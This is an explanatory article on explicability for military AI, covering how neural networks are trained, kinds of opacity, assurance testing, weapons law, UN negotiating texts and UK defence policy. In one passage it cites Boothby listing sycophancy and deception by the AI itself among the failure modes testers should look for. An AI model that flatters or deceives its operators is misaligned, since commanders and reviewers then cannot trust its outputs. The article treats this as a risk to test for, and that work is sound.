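# Explicability requirements for military and safety-critical AI, and whether learned models can meet them

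## What explicability means and what defence assurance must show

Explicability is the ability of the people accountable for a system to understand and explain how it produces its outputs. It has become a concern for armed forces and safety-critical industries because more and more of their software consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. A defence ministry that fields such a model has to satisfy itself that the model is safe, that its use is lawful and that it does its job. Engineers can do much of this for conventional software by tracing its behaviour back to the code, but they mostly cannot trace a learned model's behaviour this way, and people disagree about what they should do instead.

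A small reconnaissance drone illustrates most of the difficulty. It carries a camera and a neural network, the usual kind of learned model for images. The network labels every vehicle in the picture as a tank, armoured carrier, lorry, ambulance or car. A human operator on the ground sees each label with a confidence figure and decides what to report. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, covers software of this kind. The drone is unarmed, but a commander may later order a strike based on a label, so a labelling error could kill an ambulance crew.

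### How training produces a model that nobody wrote

The developers of the vehicle recogniser start by collecting images and having people mark each vehicle and name its type. This work is slow, and Schraagen (2024) notes in the introduction to a book on military AI that it is often too burdensome to be feasible.

The network itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Pixel values go in at one end and a score for each label comes out at the other. At the start the weights are random, so the labels are worthless. The developers then choose a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the network's scores and the correct label into a single number. For each batch of images, a training program works out how the loss would change if each weight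 moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

The program repeats this many times. The developers test the result on images they kept out of training, adjust the data or the settings, and train again until they are satisfied with the error rates.

People make decisions when developing a learned model. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, treats training data as a partial statement of the requirements, for example that pictures like these are cats, or that the system should slow down when approaching an obstacle. The loss function also expresses requirements. In Dstl's example of a road sign reader, mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is far worse than most other errors,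 so a loss function that treats all errors alike would be a poor choice. For the vehicle recogniser, somebody has to decide how much worse it is to call an ambulance an armoured carrier than to call a lorry a car. A developer can explain and defend that decision, but nobody decided the value of any particular weight.

An engineer with the finished file can nevertheless read every weight and record every intermediate number for a given frame. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that such a print-out is a true account of the decision, since it is the calculation itself. But for all but the most trivial problems, they add, it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Someone who asks why the network labelled a lorry as a tank wants an answer about tracks, a turret or a shadow, and the file does not label its numbers in those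 terms. A single weight typically affects the scores for many labels across many images, so the engineer can learn almost nothing from its value alone. By Schraagen's count, a deep network has tens of millions of weights.

Size is only one reason models are hard to interpret. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that a model's structure may not match the features a person would use for the same decision, so the model would still be hard to interpret even if people could inspect it. They cite image classifiers that make mistakes when someone adds noise too faint for a human eye to notice.

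Sheh and Monteath distinguish explaining how a model used the features of its input from explaining how training led it to use them that way. In their example, an autonomous military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Those in charge would want to know which parts of the image produced the label. They would also want to know what in the training data led to the mistake, because that may suggest where else the machine will repeat it and how to fix it. Suppose the vehicle recogniser calls a snow-covered lorry a tank. A highlighted picture might show that the snow raised the "tank" score, but only the history of the data would show that most of the tank photographs came from a winter exercise. Snow would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in the field.

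A good test score does not rule this out. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within an hour. The developers trained both on 1,839 patient admissions and tested them on 231 others. They scored 86.5 and 87.1 per cent, and were just as close on a second standard measure of accuracy. The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, which scores each input's importance to the output, and found that the networks relied on different inputs despite their similar accuracy. One placed almost no importance on age, gender or ethnicity, and relied more on matters a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the mode of the ventilator. The other gave age and gender considerably more importance.

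McDermid and colleagues warn that a model that does not use gender is not necessarily less biased. DeepLIFT gives post-hoc explanations, which means it is a separate method applied after training to explain a model's output. The usefulness of such an explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed.

### Kinds of opacity

People call a model like this a black box for more than one reason. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a study of transparency in military AI, describes both the complexity of the technology and the secrecy around it. Complexity keeps everyone, including the developers, from understanding the model, while secrecy affects only outsiders, as when a supplier protects its product or a ministry classifies its test results. A contract or a security clearance can remove the secrecy but not the complexity. A ministry with full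 access to a supplier's network may still have no explanation of the tens of millions of numbers in it.

Linking AI systems together can also create opacity. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether several linked systems might be impossible to explain as a whole, even if each can be explained separately. The vehicle recogniser may well become part of such a combination, with its labels feeding a second program that tracks vehicles and a third that ranks them by importance.

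Finally, explicability depends on who receives the explanation. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who trained the network may mean nothing to a sergeant using the system, in which case the system remains opaque to the sergeant.

### Explicability and its neighbours

The term "explicability" comes from civilian ethics. In 2018 the AI4People initiative, in a paper by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, compared six published sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all. Most of them fitted under four headings already used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The rest were related demands under various names, including transparency, accountability and intelligibility. Floridi and colleagues combined these into a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible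 for the way it works (accountability). They argued that the other four principles depend on this one, since nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm, or hold anyone accountable for the harm, without some understanding of what it does and why.

The campaign group Article 36 brought the idea into the debate on weapons. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* treats opacity as a barrier both to predicting what a weapon will do and to holding people to account afterwards. British defence policy has a similar principle called "understanding". The 2022 text is reproduced in *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with Dstl. In it, the ministry acknowledges that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully, and commits to being able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" to a level that satisfies the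 people formally accountable. Because this wording allows audits of outputs alone, an auditor may never learn how the system works.

People across the field use these terms loosely. Marijan reports that for some governments transparency means disclosing information about how they test their systems, while for others it means that their own commanders understand those systems and can step in when something goes wrong. The definitions below distinguish these ideas.

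**Explainability**, one part of explicability, is the capacity to give a particular person an understandable account of one output or of a model's general behaviour. The recogniser has some explainability if the drone operator's screen can faithfully colour the pixels that raised the "tank" score. But it still lacks explicability if no one can say who approved the training images or who accepted the known error rate.

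**Transparency** is openness about how a system was built, on what data, by whom and with what known limits. A developer could publish the recogniser's code, images, weights and test results and still not know why it mislabelled a particular lorry. Conversely, a supplier could show a customer which of a classifier's ten short rules produced each label, but refuse to disclose the data behind the rules.

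**Predictability** is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances, whether or not they know why. After months over the same training area, operators may know that the recogniser misses about one lorry in twenty by day and many more at dusk, without knowing why. With a route planner that follows five written rules, an engineer can explain every turn after the flight but could not have predicted the path, because it depended on wind and other aircraft. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a widely held view that military AI should both do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand.

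### What assurance has to show

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements in its intended use. Dstl notes that it is not a guarantee. The evidence covers both how developers worked and the finished product. Engineers usually arrange it in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and to the known doubts. Dstl also wants assurers to look for negative evidence, because if they find none, they probably have not looked hard enough.

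Much of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). By Dstl's definitions, a test checks one specific function, such as whether the recogniser labels a particular photograph of a tank as a tank, and ends in a pass or a fail. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use, such as trial flights, into an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. The recogniser could pass verification by meeting a specification of 95 per cent accuracy on tanks and lorries, but fail validation because the operators needed to tell lorries from ambulances, which the specification did not cover.

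Such results hold only for certain conditions. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For the recogniser, it might be daylight, temperate farmland, a height below 500 metres and one model of camera. Good results there are little evidence of how well it would work in a desert at dusk. Under Dstl's guide, the conditions also include faults and enemy interference, so testers need to consider images from a faulty camera and images that an enemy has tampered with, and painted decoys are common in war.

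This procedure is harder to apply to learned models. For conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into smaller, more precise ones until each matches a piece of design they can check, then use those checks to argue that the software meets the broad requirement. Dstl explains that this chain is missing for a learned model, because many of its requirements are defined imprecisely, through the training data. The pieces of evidence fit together less well, and when a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change. McDermid and colleagues doubted that assurance for machine learning would ever match the rigour of the standards for conventional software, so they thought explainability might come to play a larger part in it.

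Weapons also require a legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies in peacetime as well as in war (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that states carry out the review as early as they can, and in any case before they use the weapon. The reviewing authority may approve the project, halt it, require changes or restrict how forces may use the result.

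Boothby discusses reviews of systems that support human decisions as well as reviews of autonomous ones. Although a camera with a labelling program is not obviously a weapon, the recogniser would count as a decision-support system once its labels began to inform strikes. Boothby also explains that a reviewer normally judges a system for its intended circumstances of use. The ministry needs new legal advice if it later sends the drone to a different kind of war.

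### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Six roles recur in defence, and the people in each want to know something different about the vehicle recogniser.

| Role | Question | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which cues does the network rely on, and what should I change when it fails? | During training |
| Assurer | Does the evidence justify confidence across the stated conditions, and what doubts remain? | Before release and after each update |
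| Legal reviewer | Could our forces use this lawfully in the intended circumstances, and under what restrictions? | Before first use, and when the use changes |
| Commander | What can I rely on it for in this mission, and where does it fail? | Before and during an operation |
| Operator | Should I accept this label? | Within seconds |
| Accident investigator | Why did it give that label on that day, and will it happen again? | After the event |

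McDermid and colleagues similarly distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. A regulator deciding on approval wants a global explanation before the system is deployed, and an investigator wants both kinds afterwards. An operator needs a local explanation at the moment of decision, but it may not help. The same researchers doubt that explanations given while the car is moving would help the driver of an automated car. *How much understanding is sufficient?*, another of the training cards made with Dstl, says that operators need a practical understanding of how the system behaves, how it fails and what its limits are, while developers need full technical documentation, including the history of the data.

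Commanders depend on work that others have already done. According to Boothby, they may assume that the systems their state issues to them comply with the law, within any limits set by the weapons review or the official concept of use. They therefore need a short, honest statement of those limits more than an explanation of how the network works. If the reviewer had no way to find the limits, the commander will not know that they are missing.

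No technical method can answer all six questions. A map of important pixels may show an investigator what drove a label, but not why it was acceptable to field a recogniser that nobody had tried in snow. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods in general describe but do not justify. The justification has to come from the people who chose the data, set the balance between kinds of error and approved the release.

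### Four positions

There is little dispute that learned models are hard to explain, but four conclusions are in circulation about what follows for defence.

- A weapon must not rest on a process that nobody can explain.
- Tested performance is enough, provided that the tests are good and the risks are known, even if single outputs remain unexplained.
- For critical decisions, developers should use only readable models, which are simple enough in form for a person to follow the calculation directly.
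- Those responsible for a system owe explanations that differ by stage and audience, so that each person gets the account which their own decision requires.

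## The case that a weapon must not rest on an unexplained process

Campaigners, the Red Cross and some military lawyers hold that armed forces should not attack people based on a process that nobody can explain. They argue from existing duties. A commander has to foresee what an attack will do. Before any attack, the state has to judge whether it could use the weapon lawfully. If the attack goes wrong, investigators have to find out why and who is responsible. All these duties are harder to fulfil when nobody understands how the weapon works, so the people who use it may be unable to obey the law even if they want to.

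A person can foresee what a system will do without knowing why it does it. The philosopher Nathan Wood therefore objects that a force needs only predictability. Whether he is right depends on the duty, because carrying out an attack, reviewing a weapon and conducting an inquiry require different kinds of knowledge.

### What the holders of this view propose

The campaign group Article 36 wants states to make explicability a legal requirement. The rule would prohibit weapons that function in certain ways, give reviewers a basis for examining weapons still in development, and make it easier to judge how forces used the weapons that remained lawful. The group's model is civilian law, which already requires systems to be explicable and treats an explanation as something owed to people harmed by automated processing. In war, that duty might mean telling the families of an ambulance crew why a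 weapon had treated the ambulance as a target.

The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons recommends banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because such weapons would be indiscriminate. This wording concerns effects, so a neural network that no engineer can read might still be acceptable if its users know well enough what it will hit in a given place and can account for the strikes afterwards. Article 36 is more concerned with the inner workings. In August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that "the risks have intensified" but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

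Human Rights Watch bases its case on human control. It told UN delegates in January 2026 that the effects of autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them, and that human control over force is not meaningful otherwise. On this view, an officer who activates a weapon but cannot predict or explain its effects has only nominal control over it.

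### The duty to foresee what an attack will do

The law of armed conflict has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires forces to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires forces to take feasible steps to verify a target and keep civilian harm down. All three apply before anyone fires, so they depend on what the attacker can expect.

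A related rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on opaque AI in weapons, notes that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate in 2007 because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The flight of an unguided rocket is easy to explain, but the Orkan's scatter was too wide for a city, which was enough to make it indiscriminate. A court could judge a weapon built on the vehicle recogniser in the same way, by how often and where it mislabels vehicles.

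The article also states that the law does not require perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But it cites legal writers who hold that a weapon is not controllable enough if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. A low average error rate would not meet this strict standard of predictability if the errors could turn up anywhere.

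One way to meet this requirement is to narrow the conditions in which the weapon operates. The article's example is the Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle that ran autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and fairly static. Its users did not need to understand every calculation, because less could surprise them. This option is weakest in cluttered, changing places such as enemy-held cities, where forces most want learned models. The article argues that they turn to opaque models because programmers cannot write adequate rules for such places.

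In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that predictability is not enough, because the rules on attack rely on a commander's own judgement, and a commander needs reasons to exercise it. He concedes that AI may be more accurate than people at recognising ordinary military targets, but a civilian who may have joined the fighting is a harder case. A US naval handbook says that no definition settles the matter and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the facts available. A commander who has only a machine's classification does not have those facts. Sullivan makes the same point about precautions, since it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information was used to identify it.

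How far the duty to verify requires an explanation depends on whether the commander can check the output some other way. If the recogniser labels a vehicle as a tank, an officer can verify the target by looking at the picture, and the network's reasons add little. But if a different system marks a man as a fighter on the basis of months of phone records and movements, there is no picture to look at. Unless the system can show which records counted, the officer can only accept or ignore the result, so the duty to verify does require an explanation of that single output.

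Proportionality raises a different problem because military advantage depends on the state of the campaign. Sullivan quotes Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing it. If software has already weighed the advantage against the civilian harm, the commander may not know how it did so and has lost control of the decision. An explanation would help, but so would leaving the weighing to the commander. A commander can make good use of a well-tested estimate of how many people are in a building without knowing how the program reached it, provided the commander then decides whether the target is worth the risk to those people.

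### The duty to review a weapon before use

A weapons reviewer has to forecast how a weapon will behave in future battles. *Algorithmic fog of war* quotes Switzerland's 2016 position that it "must be possible to ensure" that a weapon's operation will not breach the principle of distinction. The article treats this mainly as a question of reliability, meaning the probability that a system will perform satisfactorily for a given time under specified conditions. Testers can estimate that probability without knowing how the system works internally.

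Their estimate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. The article cites computer science literature for the point that, for complex tasks, nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail. It compares explanation to an exam in which students have to show their working. A reviewer with good evidence that the recogniser identifies tanks by their tracks and turrets would have some reason to expect it to work in an untested landscape. If it turned out to rely on snow, the reviewer would know where to expect failures.

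So a review calls for an explanation of the model's general behaviour, as evidence for a prediction of what the weapon will do. Other evidence can partly replace that explanation. Testers can try more landscapes, and the reviewer can limit approval to the conditions they tested. But the reviewer cannot approve the weapon for wide use on a narrow set of tests and trust that the network has learned the right thing.

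This may be why *Algorithmic fog of war* reaches a more moderate conclusion than its subtitle, "When lack of transparency violates the law of armed conflict", suggests. It concludes that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using *fully* opaque AI could violate it. The article distinguishes strong black boxes, which reveal nothing, from weak ones, whose variables people can roughly rank by importance. Methods such as DeepLIFT produce such rankings for ordinary neural networks. If the rankings are faithful, few networks are fully opaque and the prohibition would cover little, but otherwise it might cover most of the image recognisers that armed forces want to buy. The article recommends that states decide what standard of reliability, perhaps a numerical one, they would accept from an opaque system, since they can never rule out a failure in an unusual case.

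### The duty to account for what went wrong

Suppose the recogniser labels an ambulance as an armoured carrier and a commander orders a strike on it. Two inquiries follow, and they need different evidence.

One argument concerns blame. Investigators ask what the commander knew, what the operator saw on the screen, what limits the weapons review had set and whether anyone ignored them. They can answer most of these questions from orders, logs and test reports, without examining the network. Article 36 is concerned with cases where all these people acted properly on the information they had. The commander relied on the review, the reviewer on the tests and the testers on the data, and each can honestly say that nobody could have foreseen the error. Explaining the network afterwards would not make any of them guilty, but if there were a rule against fielding unexplained systems, whoever approved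 the system would have broken it.

The other inquiry concerns the cause. If the force has two hundred drones with the same software, all of them have the same flaw, and commanders need to know quickly what triggers it. Engineers can add ambulance pictures to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away, so the claim quoted in *Algorithmic fog of war* that "you cannot fix what you cannot understand" is not strictly true. But without knowing the cause, engineers are guessing about where else the error might occur, and the force may have to ground every drone in the meantime. Of all the duties, this one gives the clearest reason to want an explanation of a single output. It also allows the most time, since engineers can study the recorded frame for weeks.

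### Boothby's questions

William Boothby, a retired RAF lawyer, wrote ten questions for the Lieber Institute after a legal conference at US Cyber Command in April 2026. He begins with the treaty ban on indiscriminate attacks and asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He then asks whether passing tests is enough, since a system may have "produced acceptable answers" for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later lead to disaster.

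This is the most serious objection to relying on tests alone. A sound system and one that is right for bad reasons can score almost the same, as the two ventilator networks did, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. Boothby does not say that such a system is unlawful, however. He asks how far anyone can trust what they cannot explain, and whether trust has to be complete.

If it does, he reasons, a state should not buy a system that falls short of it. He thinks states will more likely treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the level required depending on what the system is for and what would happen if it failed. National policy would then have to set thresholds for different uses so that testers could measure a system against them. On his imagined scale from zero to ten, a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of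 force a high or very high score. A recogniser that only suggests where a patrol should look next could presumably pass with a lower score.

Boothby is probably right about what states will do, but the scale does not remove his earlier worry. If testers base the score on test results, a system that is right for the wrong reasons will score highly. He seems aware of this, because he also wants someone to measure how opaque the system is, and says that work on such measures is under way. Until testers have a measure they can trust, meeting a threshold of eight or nine will mostly show how confident they feel.

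His questions about testing are more practical. He wants the test data to match what the system will receive in service in kind, source and quantity, and the test tasks to match its real ones. He says testers should work closely with the developers and have a complete list of what can make the system go wrong, including bias, enemy hacking, and sycophancy and deception by the AI itself. They should also check that the system reliably warns the operator when it is not working as designed. He adds that no warning will come if the system works as designed but still does its task wrongly.

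Boothby accepts the common objection that people make mistakes too, and will probably make more as war speeds up. But he argues that others can identify, understand, forgive and learn from a person's error, whereas with AI they may not discover what went wrong in time, or at all. This delays any lessons and makes it hard to assign responsibility.

This is a good reply, but it concerns what happens after an error, not how often errors occur. If a soldier would mistake one ambulance in a hundred for a military vehicle and an unexplained system one in a thousand, civilians would be safer with the system, provided that those rates held in the field. The reply also relies too heavily on people's ability to explain themselves, since a soldier's account of a decision made in half a second may be sincere and wrong. Investigators can run a stored network again on the same frame with the snow painted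 out, but they cannot repeat the soldier's decision in this way.

Boothby does not expect the strict position to prevail in practice. Systems that search for and identify targets already exist, and a state fighting for survival will pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, even one that some readings of the law would prohibit.

### NATO's principle

Western governments have accepted part of the argument in general terms. One of the six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is "Explainability and Traceability", which, as Sullivan quotes it, requires military AI to "be appropriately understandable and transparent". The principle includes review methods, sources and procedures among the means of achieving this. Because of the word "appropriately", members can decide how much understanding is enough and who must have it.

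Sullivan sees a retreat from explainability since then. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 reaffirmed the principles but set no goals for explainability, and a US-led political declaration on military AI in 2023 did not mention it. Under that declaration, methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent and auditable", which covers how people built a model but not how the model reaches its outputs. He suspects that the success of ChatGPT encouraged developers to build first and explain later, and that many of them believe explainable models perform worse.

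### The words in the UN drafts

The longest argument over explicability in weapons has been in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block a phrase. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft known as the rolling text.

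One version of that draft called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The clause was fairly modest, since it required only that effects be adequately explainable to the people using the weapon. Still, it required more than prediction, because a user who has to explain an effect needs some account of why the weapon struck what it struck. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch criticized the clause's removal and asked the group to restore it.

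The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, retains a prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States should make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control those effects, for example by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Systems should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. These provisions all concern predictability, and a well-tested black box used within well-defined limits could satisfy them.

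The December draft applies the word "understood" to a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and lists testing, realistic simulation, guidance and training as the means of understanding them. Elsewhere it recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces" and instructions for personnel. An operator trained under these provisions would know that the recogniser does badly at dusk, but nobody would have to find out why.

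Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) welcomed the measures on interfaces and training for contributing to users' "functional understanding", which the coalition regards as a key part of meaningful human control. In another statement on the draft, the coalition argued that people's understanding of a weapon's effects also depends on the four qualities that the December text had dropped.

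The four words had returned by the group's last session, which opened on 31 August, and Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep them. On 3 September In den Bosch presented a revised draft. According to a transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so paragraph 39 now asked states to ensure that the matter "can be understood". He also kept some terms in the paragraph, most likely the four qualities, that certain delegations did not regard as agreed language in the law of armed conflict, and added a clarification of their meaning.

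With the change from "understood" to "can be understood", a state no longer has to show that its operators understand the weapon's effects, only that they could. But the new wording sets a condition for the weapon as well as for the training, since no amount of training would help if nobody could understand those effects.

US and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that they removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, along with a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI. The opposition of two major military powers makes it harder to argue that predictability is an easy standard for all sides to agree on.

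The group adopted its report that night, 4 September. Presenting it to diplomats the following week, In den Bosch said its measures against risk were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention explanation or traceability. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the loss of important paragraphs, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

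Before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that nothing in it should oblige a state to share source code or training data. A state that reads the report this way could accept the whole text and still refuse to show outsiders how a weapon works.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may also cover more than its drafters intended. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it refers to a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover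 an unarmed component merely because it could contribute to such an attack, and states might then have to put it through a weapons review. The reconnaissance drone's recogniser could be one such component, and its reviewer would have to judge it as part of combinations that nobody had yet put together.

The report went to a conference of all the treaty's members in November 2026, where a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who followed the talks for his newsletter, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States dropped both by half past three on the last night and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) reports that the 128 member countries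 have given themselves two years to develop the new rules. They left open whether the rules will be binding, and because the work again proceeds by consensus, Løvold expects the United States and Russia each to have a veto over any binding rules.

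## The case that tested performance is enough

No binding international rule sets how much explanation a state must require before it fields a learned model, so each state decides. The British defence ministry and some philosophers think that good test results can provide most of the justification for fielding one. A commander needs to know what a system will do, and trials measure that directly. An explanation of how the system works internally is at best indirect evidence, and it can be convincing but wrong. If a ministry rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain its outputs, it accepts more mistaken strikes.

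### What the British directive accepts

In paragraph 60 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain a network's individual decisions in human terms, even for people who know how it was built and trained. It adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testers can measure how often the vehicle recogniser mistakes a lorry for a tank, even though nobody may be able to say why it did so in a particular case, and the ministry can weigh that risk against the benefit of flying the drone. For this reason the ministry calls TEVV critically important.

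On its own, paragraph 60 would make explanation unnecessary, but the surrounding paragraphs still call for understanding, which paragraph 59 describes as a combination of transparency and explainability. Paragraph 61 requires project teams to identify every group that deals with the system and work out how much each needs to understand. Paragraphs 62 and 63 recommend that explanations suit each group and that people at least know when a system contains AI. Under paragraph 64, teams should find another way to give people enough understanding when security, privacy or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full visibility.

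These demands are compatible because paragraph 60 concerns the cause of one output, while the other demands mostly concern what people know about the system in general. An operator can learn from test results that the labels are unreliable at dusk, and a commander can learn which vehicles the network confuses. But an accident investigator needs the cause of one output, and the ministry accepts that nobody may be able to supply it.

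The directive could also permit a network that nobody can explain, provided that the people responsible for the risk accept it. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. It requires teams to analyse who needs to understand what, but it only recommends that they provide the explanations. Its general principle does say that systems and outputs must be "appropriately understood", but a team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if the team assesses and manages the added risk.

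The ministry's cover note makes compliance depend on how a system does something and not on what it does, which seems to contradict paragraph 60. But the lines that follow are about the choices people make during development and use and the human control they keep, and do not mention a network's internal calculation.

The ministry requires fairly strong performance to make up for missing explanations. Teams must set targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an existing method, including human judgement, they must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If so, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent". For the vehicle recogniser, the benchmark might be a human image analyst. But an overall comparison could hide a serious weakness, since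 the recogniser might beat the analyst on tanks and lorries and still mistake more ambulances for armoured carriers. Because AI can behave in opaque and unpredictable ways, teams must also judge from the start whether to use it at all in place of existing technology.

The directive dates from November 2024 and is due for review at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence called it the principal policy framework for AI in a 2025 report and does not appear to have published a revised directive since.

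### Who would use an explanation?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, supports a similar position by asking who would use an explanation and when. He starts with autonomous weapons that contain no AI, which armed forces have used for decades. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, some anti-tank munitions respond to the vibration or noise of heavy vehicles, and the close-in weapons that shoot down missiles pick out threats mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers learn in training when these weapons work and when they fail, and Wood sees no reason for them to learn the engineering.

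This is true, but it does little to support the use of opaque models. Engineers can fully explain a missile that homes on a radar signal, so it would meet an explicability requirement with no extra effort.

Wood expects weapons with simple AI to be transparent too. He adds that opacity may do little harm in the current systems that have it. He cites the AlphaDogfight Trials run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed human ones in several aspects of close-range air combat. Some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but there is little chance of mistaking a civilian for a target in a dogfight between jets.

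This part of his case is out of date. Two years later, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that can recognise soldiers, tanks and weapons in live sensor feeds. It also warns that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The same is true of a defence, so showing that a dogfighting program is acceptable gives a ministry very little evidence about a program that nominates people as targets.

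Among advanced, opaque systems, Wood first considers weapons that operate without human oversight. Nobody is there to read an explanation while such a weapon acts, and he argues that explanations given beforehand would not work as a check either. Nobody knows exactly what the weapon will meet, from what angle or in what light, so an advance explanation would either list too many factors to be manageable or leave out something important. Wood grants that the weapon can surprise its users, but so can a soldier sent into an unmapped tunnel. Even an ordinary deterministic program can surprise its users, because they do not know which inputs it will get. In his view, users need to predict only how the weapon would respond to a given situation.

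The argument works against explanations of single decisions. It is weaker against the account of general behaviour that a weapons reviewer wants, because engineers can state in one sentence that a model relies on snow, without listing every future scene.

Wood doubts that explanations will help much even when a person oversees the weapon. A brief explanation can omit the factor that caused an error. He cites an image classifier's heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much the same. A full explanation takes longer to read than combat allows, and understanding it may require a computer scientist's training.

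He also worries about false confidence. Operators who have seen a system perform well may start to treat its explanations as justifications. Their superiors may assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can run another, or treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. Wood bases these predictions on reasoning and examples, so their weight depends on what experiments with operators show.

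### Handlers and dogs

Wood thinks close teamwork between people and machines matters far more than explanation. He would assign each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, to a handler, ideally one who has trained with it from development onwards. He compares this to handling a combat assault dog. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but knows what it will usually do and when it is likely to misbehave, and can reasonably be held responsible for it. The handler may also predict that dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general.

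Wood illustrates the point with his dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing, one of which means Buddy knows there is food nearby and has to be put on the lead at once. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with.

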